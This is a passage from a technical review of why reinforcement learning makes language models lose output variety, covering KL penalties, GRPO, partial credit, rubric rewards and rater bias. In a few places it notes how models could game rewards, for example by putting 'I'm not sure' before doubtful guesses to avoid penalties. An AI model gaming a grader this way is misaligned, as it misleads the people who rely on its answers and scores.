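| Answer 1 only | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that one policy would have to move to match another. The distance from the filtered model is 0.07 for the nearly filtered policy and 0.54 for the concentrated policy. The objective is the share correct minus β times the divergence. Compared with the nearly filtered policy, the concentrated policy's share correct is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β larger, so it scores higher when β is below about 0.064. Below about 0.038, even the policy that always gives answer 1 outscores the nearly filtered one.

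A developer who lowers β to remove the last few errors also weakens the penalty for losing variety. This does no harm if training can reach the filtered model itself. If training can only get close, a policy with a few more correct answers and far less variety may score higher than one that keeps the variety.

### A policy that cannot represent the filtered model

Language models may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. To memorize one correct answer, a model only has to make each token in that answer highly probable given the tokens before it. Giving every correct answer its proper share of probability is much harder, because the model has to get the probabilities right at every point where answers branch.

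Dymetman tests this on a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model can use both earlier tokens to generate the last one, but the trained policy can use only the middle token. The policy therefore cannot reproduce the filtered model, whose last token depends on the first.

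Gradient training at β = 0.2 put 97 per cent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a policy can produce just by copying the previous token. A single sequence, 000, had 97 per cent at β = 0.1 and 99.6 per cent at β = 0.01.

The pattern held across eight random reference models, which were correct between 25 and 42 per cent of the time before training. At β = 0.02, the trained policies were correct 99.6 per cent of the time on average, and their total variation distance from the filtered model averaged 0.70. The best policies of the same type that Dymetman could find averaged 0.36.

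This comparison makes the collapsed policies look worse than they are. Dymetman also fitted policies by minimizing KL(filtered model ‖ policy), which penalizes a policy for missing any correct answer. These policies were closer to the filtered model but correct only 43 per cent of the time, so most people who wanted a correct sequence would choose a collapsed policy instead.

The policy's limits explain only part of the collapse. To be always correct, the policy has to infer the first token from the middle one, so it can produce at most three different sequences. A policy that divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to their reference probabilities is as accurate as one that always writes 000, and it is closer to the reference model, so it scores higher at every positive β. The policy's limits therefore account for the drop from nine sequences to three, but the drop from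 three to one must have been a failure of the optimization. Dymetman found the same failure in a policy that could represent the filtered model. Gradient training at a small β still collapsed, though starting from a solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues find the cause in that route. In their idealized training without a penalty, each answer has one adjustable number, its logit. The logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the policy's average reward).

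Let w be the probability of the wrong answer, 27. The average reward is 1 − w, so 23 and 29 both have an advantage of w. The difference between their update rates is

rate of change of log( p₂₃ / p₂₉ ) = ( p₂₃ − p₂₉ ) × w

Equal rewards therefore do not keep the answers tied, and 23, which starts ahead, pulls further ahead. The advantage shrinks here as the policy stops making mistakes. Sinha and colleagues argue that an answer's update keeps growing with its probability, so the odds grow exponentially and collapse is unavoidable, but their argument treats the advantage as roughly constant. Solving the equations from the reference probabilities gives the following course.

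| Probability of 27 | Odds of 23 over 29 | Probability of 29 | Training time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 66 |
| 0.001 | 10.7 | 0.09 | 570 |

The odds never stop growing, so collapse is inevitable if training runs forever. Late in training, however, they rise only roughly with the square root of time, and each tenfold cut in errors takes about nine times as long as the one before. A model whose training stops at a 1 per cent error rate still answers 29 about a fifth of the time. If the reference model had never made a mistake, the odds would not have changed.

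GRPO follows the same course faster, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the updates about ten times as large when 1 per cent of answers are wrong. Groups with no wrong answer contribute nothing, and when 0.1 per cent of answers are wrong, about 94 per cent of groups of 64 have none. Real training also takes finite steps based on a handful of samples, so chance can separate two tied answers even when they start out exactly equal, and probably does so faster than these equations suggest. A real model's answers also share parameters, so reinforcing one can raise or lower the probability of another, an effect the equations leave out.

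Earlier theory explains little about how training treats tied actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a lower bound on the size of the gradient that depends on the combined probability of all the best actions, not on how that probability is divided among them, but its subsequent results assume a single best action. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) makes the same assumption for its convergence rate and explains that the assumption is hard to drop because training may favor one optimal action at the expense of another.

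### What the penalty changes

Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But an objective with a KL penalty is no longer expected return, so their condition excludes it. The penalty in effect subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each answer's reward. Once the odds of 23 over 29 rise above their original 1.5, the penalty subtracts more from the reward for 23 than from the reward for 29, which pushes the odds back toward 1.5. The objective has only one optimum, where 29 keeps about 40 per cent of the probability at any β below about 0.2.

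How much this helps during training depends on β. In the table, the odds have reached 4.1 when 27 has fallen to 1 per cent. With the penalty included in the equation, the odds at that point shrink if β is above about 0.018 and keep growing if it is below. At β = 0.001, they would start to shrink only after 27 had become much rarer, and the recovery would take thousands of units of training time. A developer who stopped the run when accuracy levelled off would see a collapsed policy and might well conclude that the objective had caused it.

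In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn propose limiting how much any one reward can change the policy in total. Standard training compares an answer's reward with an average for the whole policy. Their method compares it with the reward the model already predicts for that answer, so the updates stop once the prediction is accurate. In the simplest case, training adds the reward to the answer's starting logit and then stops, which gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β = 1. The two primes would keep their original odds relative to each other, but the model would still answer 27 about 20 per cent of the time unless the developer scaled up the rewards. They tried the method on a tiny transformer playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model did not collapse to a single strategy, but the results varied from run to run, and the policy may have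 been drifting towards choosing at random.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's probability. Their GRPO version, IPS-GRPO, estimates that probability from how often each outcome appears in a group. Suppose a group of eight contains 23 five times, 29 once and 27 twice. Each 23 gets 1/(5/8), or 1.6, and the single 29 gets 8, so both primes get a total of 8. Each 27 gets 0 because it isn't prime. A minimum frequency, ε, keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

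In the idealized equations, the log-odds of 23 over 29 now change at a rate of −2(p₂₃ − p₂₉), so the two probabilities converge to an even split. The filtered model would instead keep the reference model's 60 to 40 split. Which is better depends on whether the reference model's preference carries any information. It probably doesn't for two primes, but if the outputs are two ways of writing a program, the more common one may be easier to read.

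One experiment shows how an outcome can be common for reasons unrelated to its quality. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, where the policy could reach one by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. IPS-GRPO kept visiting the two about equally often, but it still settled on a few of the paths to each. The gain was smaller on a four-dimensional version of the grid with several targets than in two dimensions. In the four-dimensional version, the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

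The language-model tests used HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with complete lists of valid answers. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and 0 otherwise. They measured what share of the valid answers the model found over many samples. FlowRL, an earlier method, also aims to match the distribution of rewards.

| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures seen from above | Boolean expressions |
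|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The differences are large, and the task fits the theory closely, with many exactly tied answers and a verifier that recognizes all of them. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of the variety IPS-GRPO preserved and how much it added. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Across fifteen combinations of group size and ε on the causal graphs, the share ranged from 17.6 to 43.9 per cent, and the table reports the highest. With groups of four, the method was barely better than GRPO.

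The molecule results, where the rewards are not simply pass or fail, call for more caution. On SYNTH with a minimum reward of 0.85, ordinary REINVENT found 418 molecules and the version with inverse probability scaling found 1,580. But GX-Chen and colleagues got 1,614 from ordinary REINVENT on the same task with the same number of reward evaluations. On ALL-AMIDE at 0.80, Sinha and colleagues' baseline found one molecule in 5,000 evaluations and their method found 1,478, while GX-Chen and colleagues' baseline found 5,433 in 10,000. Much of the reported gain probably comes from an unusually weak baseline. The strongest evidence for the method is on SYNTH at 0.80, where it found 7,371 molecules, more than any result GX-Chen and colleagues report for that task, including MARA's.

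Inverse probability scaling also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for a number or a graph, but harder for a proof. If all eight answers in a group are differently worded proofs, each has a frequency of one eighth, so every correct proof earns a reward of 8 instead of 1. GRPO's normalization then cancels this common factor, so the scaling has no effect.

### Training towards the filtered model

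*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to identify outcomes by making the filtered model an explicit target. Choosing how to measure the distance to that target is difficult. KL(policy ‖ filtered model) is infinite if the policy gives any wrong answer nonzero probability, which a language model always does. KL(filtered model ‖ policy) is finite and penalizes missing correct answers, but it does not depend on which wrong answers the policy gives.

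Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of measures between these two. (Both compare the policy with the filtered model, unlike the KL penalty, which compares it with the reference model.) Each sampled answer receives the training signal

( filtered probability / policy probability )^(1 − α) − 1

with a cap on very large values. Suppose training has reached a policy that answers 23 with probability 0.80, 29 with 0.19 and 27 with 0.01.

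| α | Signal for 23 | Signal for 29 | Signal for 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 1.11 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.45 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.003 | 0.007 | −1 |

At α = 0, the signal strongly favors 29, which the policy gives less often than the filtered model does. At α = 0.99, the two primes are nearly tied again, and the method behaves much like ordinary training on a pass/fail reward.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorems in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs automatically. Of all the methods they compared, α-DPG with low values of α had the highest chance of proving a theorem at least once in 256 attempts. High values gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. So α adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and variety but does not remove it. Calculating the filtered probabilities also requires the share of the reference model's attempts that pass, and samples give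 a poor estimate of that share for theorems the model almost never proves, which may be the ones where variety is most valuable.

Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean study, regards it as support for moving away from the usual penalty. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) disagree in *SAGE*, arguing that the forward direction puts probability on answers that earn no reward, and that dropping the penalty altogether makes reward hacking more likely. Dymetman's small experiment supports the first objection, since the policies fitted in the forward direction were right only 43 per cent of the time. Those policies were deliberately too simple for their task, so the loss of accuracy for a large language model is likely to be smaller.

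Lee and colleagues keep the usual penalty but change what it compares the policy with. They multiply each answer's reference probability by a guide value, q, which is larger for answers that contain unlikely tokens or pass through points where many continuations were plausible. At the optimum, the odds between two correct answers are the reference odds times the ratio of their guide values. If q were 1.5 times as large for 29 as for 23, the two would be equally probable. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, they report better results on competition problems with both one attempt and 256.

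Their explanation of why this is necessary is only partly right. They say that the usual penalty concentrates probability on answers the reference model already favors, but with a pass/fail reward the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. If 60 per cent of the model's answers were already correct, a correct answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would rise to about once in 600,000. Groups of 64 training samples will almost never include it. The guide values can make such answers common enough to sample, but they don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so they also raise the probability of rare mistakes, which the reward then has to remove.

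## Partial credit and answers that are nearly right

A pass/fail reward gives training no signal when every attempt at a hard problem fails. Partial credit avoids this by giving more reward to attempts that get further, but it also produces many scores that are close together.

### Ways to give partial credit

For code, partial credit is usually the share of unit tests (small automatic checks of what a program does) that the program passes. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also gives credit to programs that pass no tests, with a reward of 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, and 0.6 for printing anything. Beyond that, the reward is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed. A program that only prints "hello" therefore gets 0.6, while one that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.96.

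Developers often score written answers with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth some number of points. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

Other schemes give marks for the intermediate steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train models to compare two answers and explain which is better. They check each explanation against a list of key points. If it covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its mark is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). An explanation that covers three of four points correctly and omits the fourth scores 0.86. If it gets the fourth wrong instead, it scores 0.75.

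A scheme can also give credit for admitting uncertainty, by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a correct one.

### Three definitions of an acceptable answer

Suppose a model writes four programs for a coding task with ten tests, and they score 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4. The third program fails one test and may be useless. Its gap of 0.1 is not a true near-tie, because the tests measure it reliably, but a rule based only on the size of the gap treats it as one. A softmax over the scores at a temperature of 0.1 would return the third program about 16 per cent of the time.

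More thorough testing can make this worse. If the task had 100 tests and the third program failed just one, the same softmax would return it 31 per cent of the time.

A system that draws evenly among acceptable answers needs a definition of "acceptable". The table compares three definitions on this task and on two harder ones.

| Scores of the four programs | Full marks only | Fixed threshold of 0.85 | Within 0.1 of the best |
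|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 | 2 correct | 2 correct, 1 faulty | 2 correct, 1 faulty |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | none | 2 faulty | 3 faulty |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0 | none | none | 3 faulty |

Requiring full marks is the safest choice for code that somebody will run. If no program qualifies, the system has to try again or tell the user that it failed. A program that gets full marks may still be wrong, because the tests may be incomplete.

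A fixed threshold makes sense when a partly successful answer is useful in proportion to its score. A program that sorts 90 per cent of a user's photos into the right albums has done most of the job. But a score of 0.9 on an easy set of tests may represent less success than 0.6 on a hard one.

A rule that accepts outputs within a margin of the best score, like a percentile threshold in MARA, always accepts at least one output, even if the whole batch is bad. A margin suits scores that contain random error, but unit tests normally give the same result every time, so the right margin for them is close to zero. With a margin of zero, the rule picks only among programs that tie for the best score, and those may all be broken.

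### How GRPO magnifies small gaps

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes information about the absolute size of the gaps between scores. The table shows the advantages with and without this division. An answer's advantage sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down.

| Scores in the group | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
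| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58 (three times), +1.73 | −0.25 (three times), +0.75 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 1.00 | −0.58 (three times), +1.73 | −0.025 (three times), +0.075 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | −0.58 (three times), +1.73 | −0.0025 (three times), +0.0075 |
| 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The groups in the last two rows of the table differ by one hundredth of a point in a single score, yet one produces a full-strength update and the other produces none.

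A pass/fail reward limits this magnification because a group with at least one pass and one failure can't have a very small standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that with one correct answer in a group of eight, the division makes the advantages nearly three times as large. For groups of 64 to 128, the factor can reach about ten. Partial credit has no such limit. In the row with 0.81, the factor is about 230.

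Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They were concerned that, under a pass/fail reward, this division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, because the rewards for those questions have a small standard deviation. In a group of eight that splits seven to one, the example in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer in an even split.

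Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length, which had reduced the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both methods. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test questions without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 27 hours of training on eight processors.

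These results are weak evidence about near-ties. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, and the main improvement was in length, which the second division affects directly. Their reward was also pass/fail, so no group contained near-equal scores such as 0.80 and 0.81.

When nearly correct programs get partial credit, dropping the division weakens the training signal for a correct one. In the group with three scores of 0.90 and one of 1.00, the correct program's advantage falls to 0.075, a tenth of what it would be with a pass/fail reward, also without the division. With or without the division, the formula doesn't account for whether a small gap in scores matters.

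A compromise is to enlarge the small constant in the formula's denominator. With a constant of 0.03, the highest score's advantage would fall from 1.73 to 0.22 in the group with 0.81, but only to 1.02 in the group with 0.90s and to 1.62 in the pass/fail group. Setting the constant to the scorer's typical error would therefore suppress most meaningless gaps. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that DAPO, another variant of GRPO, removes tied groups. That would not suppress these gaps, because a group with a single 0.81 among the 0.80s is not fully tied and stays in.

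### Partial credit for code

A very bad answer in the group causes a different problem. If four programs score 0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives the two faulty programs at 0.9 an advantage of +0.49 each and the correct program +0.74, so the faulty programs together receive more reinforcement than the correct one. Under a pass/fail reward, each faulty program would get −0.58.

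Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether partial credit nevertheless helps. They trained three open models on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 sampled programs per problem and no KL penalty, and compared a pass/fail reward with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved on one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16).

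| Model and method | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, partial credit | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit made little difference to pass@1, except on Qwen3-4B, where it lowered the score. Pass@16 was about two points lower with partial credit in every comparison. These differences are small for 403 problems, but they are all in the same direction and suggest that partial credit makes later attempts slightly less likely to succeed when the first one fails.

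Under GRPO, the main model learned faster at first with partial credit than with pass/fail rewards, but the advantage was gone by the end of training. The early gain was smaller under RLOO, which omits GRPO's division. Li and colleagues suggest that the division magnified the rewards of partly correct programs while fully correct ones were rare. Partial credit did not end up better than pass/fail under RLOO either.

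Partial credit gave training more varied scores. In groups whose scores were not all equal, 47 per cent of the scores were between 0 and 1. But the higher-scoring programs were often no closer to a correct solution.

In one problem, the program had to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84 per cent of the tests before the products became so large that it ran out of time. Another attempt was close to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Training made the first approach more likely and the second less likely, although the second was easier to repair.

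To see how common this was, Li and colleagues took 392 problems where none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, compare each failed program with a correct one and judge whether a small patch could fix it or its approach was unproductive. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the problems, and in 116 of those (36.5 per cent) an unproductive program scored highest. In 225 of the 392 (57.4 per cent), GRPO would have reinforced at least one unproductive program while discouraging at least one that was nearly right. DeepSeek-R1's judgments may contain errors, but a score that is highest for an unproductive program in over a third of cases is a poor guide to which failed program a user should start from.

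They also measured the effect of a single training step on these problems. Rewarding partial passes barely changed the probability of a known correct program. Adding a correct program with slightly different wording to the group raised that probability noticeably.

Li and colleagues then tried two changes to the scheme. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4 per cent and a pass@16 of 55.3 per cent, no better than ordinary partial credit. Switching to pass/fail after the first third of training produced 40.6 and 57.8 per cent, almost the same as using pass/fail throughout. They tested only small models on coding tasks, so partial credit may work better where progress towards a solution is easier to measure.

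The reward in *EnGRICH* gives partial credit only to correct answers. A response in an invalid format gets −1, the wrong choice between two answers gets 0, and the right choice gets 1 + λq, where q is the mark for the explanation and λ sets its weight. The explanation earns nothing when the choice is wrong, because rewarding it could encourage reward hacking, where a model collects reward without doing the task. Training subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in q among correct choices have only small effects.

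When every choice in a group is wrong, the scores tie at 0 again. The training system then picks one failed response at random, gives the model a list of the key points it missed or got wrong, and has it try again without revealing the right choice. If the revision succeeds, it replaces the original. Models trained this way did better on seven benchmarks than models trained with GRPO on correctness and format alone. That comparison tests the new reward and the revisions together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

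### Rubric totals that tie

Answers with the same rubric total can also differ in important ways. Suppose a user describes chest pain and the rubric has five equally weighted criteria. One answer leaves out only the advice to call an ambulance, and another leaves out only how doctors diagnose a heart attack. Both score 0.8. If these are the best answers available, sampling them with equal probability gives the user the dangerous one half the time. Greedy selection does no better unless its tie-breaking rule happens to favor the safe answer.

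Yazdani and colleagues replace the total with an estimate of each answer's overall quality. Their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), borrows from a statistical approach to scoring exams. Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones. The method assumes that an answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

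Φ( a(z − b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. RRT starts from a normal distribution over quality and finds the value of z that is most probable given all the criteria the answer met and missed. That value becomes the reward.

For example, suppose a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 0 and 1, both with a discrimination of 1, and the starting distribution has a variance of 1. An answer that meets only the harder criterion gets a quality of about 0.30, while one that meets only the easier criterion gets about 0.25. If the criteria were worth equal points, both answers would score 0.5.

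This breaks the tie by difficulty, which may have little to do with importance. If the easier criterion is the advice to call an ambulance, the answer that omits it gets the higher reward. RRT also ignores the rubric's points, so a developer cannot prevent this by giving the advice more points. GRPO then magnifies the gap between 0.25 and 0.30 through its division, whereas the tied totals would have produced no update.

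RRT broke only some of the ties. In groups of eight answers to medical prompts, 5.8 per cent of pairs tied under rubric points and 3.6 per cent under RRT. On science prompts, the share fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 per cent. Most of the pairs that still tied had probably met the same criteria.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with both kinds of reward. Averaged over four datasets, its answers met 75.1 per cent of the criteria after training with RRT and 73.4 per cent after training with points. With two other models, RRT scored 0.2 percentage points lower and 0.1 higher. Each comparison used a single training run per method, so the gain on the first model may be partly luck.

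They also measured the judge's consistency by collecting three verdicts on each criterion. On average, 1.27 per cent of verdicts disagreed with the consensus. If such errors are independent, an answer judged on 20 criteria has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one wrong verdict. Each wrong verdict would move the score by 0.05 if the criteria have equal weight. A margin of one criterion is therefore reasonable for a rubric of this length. The system should first exclude any answer that fails an essential criterion, such as the advice to call an ambulance, and apply the margin only to the rest.

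### Credit for "I don't know"

Pass/fail grading gives "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining is then never the best strategy. Even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01. Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

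They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which does not match its own formula.) Some of the prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deduct 100 points for a wrong answer, so answering pays only above 99 per cent confidence.

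Penalizing wrong answers is equivalent to giving partial credit for "I don't know". If the scores are shifted and rescaled so that a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets 1, "I don't know" gets t, the threshold. The two versions produce identical advantages when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the version with penalties produces larger advantages, ten times larger when t is 0.9.

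With a threshold of 75 per cent, abstaining scores 0.75, and an answer that is 76 per cent likely to be right scores 0.76 on average. Choosing between them at random barely lowers the expected score, provided that the threshold reflects how much harm an error would do. The threshold needs to be much higher for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

Another drawback of sampling is that users can get a guess by asking again. If a policy answers "I don't know" 75 per cent of the time and guesses otherwise, a user who asks three times has a 58 per cent chance of getting at least one guess. Always choosing whichever is more probable, abstaining or answering, would prevent this. But greedy decoding can hide uncertainty when a model does guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. If it had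 returned the same wrong date each time, it would have looked more reliable than it was.

During GRPO training, even a tiny credit for abstaining can have a large effect. If a group contains three wrong answers and one "I don't know" worth 0.1, the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were worth 1. A model could learn to abstain on hard questions that it might have solved with more attempts.

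The size of the credit matters more when the group also contains a correct answer. With one correct answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, training makes abstaining more likely only if its credit is above one third, the share of correct answers among the other three. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

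Graders also have to decide what counts as abstaining. One rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) treats a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure", so "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" counts as an abstention even if Paris is correct. If a developer used this rule in training, a model could avoid every penalty by putting "I'm not sure" before each doubtful guess.

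## How human raters break ties

People who compare two equally good answers often pick one anyway, and a reward model learns from their choices. Random picks would largely cancel out over many comparisons, and the reward model would score the two answers about equally. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters instead lean towards familiar text. It cites findings from psychology that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. The paper calls this preference typicality bias. A reward model that learns it scores typical answers higher than their quality warrants, and training can then magnify the effect.

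### A bonus for typical text

Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε

R_true is the real quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log-probability is a proxy for typicality, because a model trained to predict a large amount of human text gives familiar wording a high probability. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the odds between answers.

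Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each answer's weight by π_ref(y) to the power α/β. The reference probability was already in the formula once, so the two combine:

G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp( R_true(y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers have the same true quality, the exponential is the same for all of them, so the odds between any two are the reference model's odds raised to the power γ. With no bias, γ is 1 and training leaves the reference odds unchanged, as it does in theory under a pass/fail reward. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ.

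### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the answer to which a base model (one without any chat training) assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than another equally correct answer would be rated more helpful about 59 per cent of the time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

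Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and it is probably also more typical of published text. Some of the raters' measured bias toward typical text may therefore be sound judgment about writing.

A second test covered four more datasets and five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs were not matched for correctness and the better answer may simply have been more probable. The ratings in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they are little evidence of how people choose.

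The estimate also doesn't match the formula, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, the difference in the total is 100 times the difference in the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 in the formula. The table shows how much this matters if Ash, Pebble and Misty are equally good and the reference model suggests them in the ratio 50 : 20 : 5.

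| α in the formula | β | γ | Ash | Pebble | Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| 0.0057 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.681 | 0.259 | 0.060 |
| 0.57 | 1 | 1.57 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.021 |
| 0.57 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

At β = 0.1, the bias is enough to cause collapse when the answers are one-token names. With 100-token answers, it would hardly change the odds at that β, but lowering β to 0.001 would bring γ back to 6.7. Zhang and colleagues are right that any positive bias sharpens the distribution, but whether the effect is large enough to matter depends on answer length and β.

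Typicality bias also cannot explain any variety that a model loses before it trains on preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at successive stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It fell again to 10.8 per cent after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. About seven tenths of the loss came before DPO, although some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence.

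*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to a different stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, but DPO reduced it until 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, though, so users often should get answers with the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that typicality affects ratings, but their experiments change the prompt, not the ratings. Training one model on the original ratings and another on ratings with the typicality bias removed would test more directly how much collapse the bias causes.

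### Asking for a list with probabilities

Their remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user prompts the model for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each. A program can then draw one answer from the list, either using the stated probabilities or giving each answer an equal chance.

The idea is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, but the most typical reply depends on the request. When asked for a kitten's name, the model outputs Ash. When asked for three names, it lists Ash, Pebble and Misty, and picking evenly from the list gives each name to a third of users. If the list also includes probabilities of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, picking names with those probabilities restores the reference model's proportions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can reproduce the reference distribution exactly. The proof assumes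 the listed probabilities are accurate, which only an experiment can check.

In one test, researchers asked models to name US states with a probability for each, then compared the average over ten trials with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 0.44 for an even distribution over the states. The stated probabilities were therefore informative, although a state's frequency in web text is only a rough guide to how often a base model would name it.

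### Results by task

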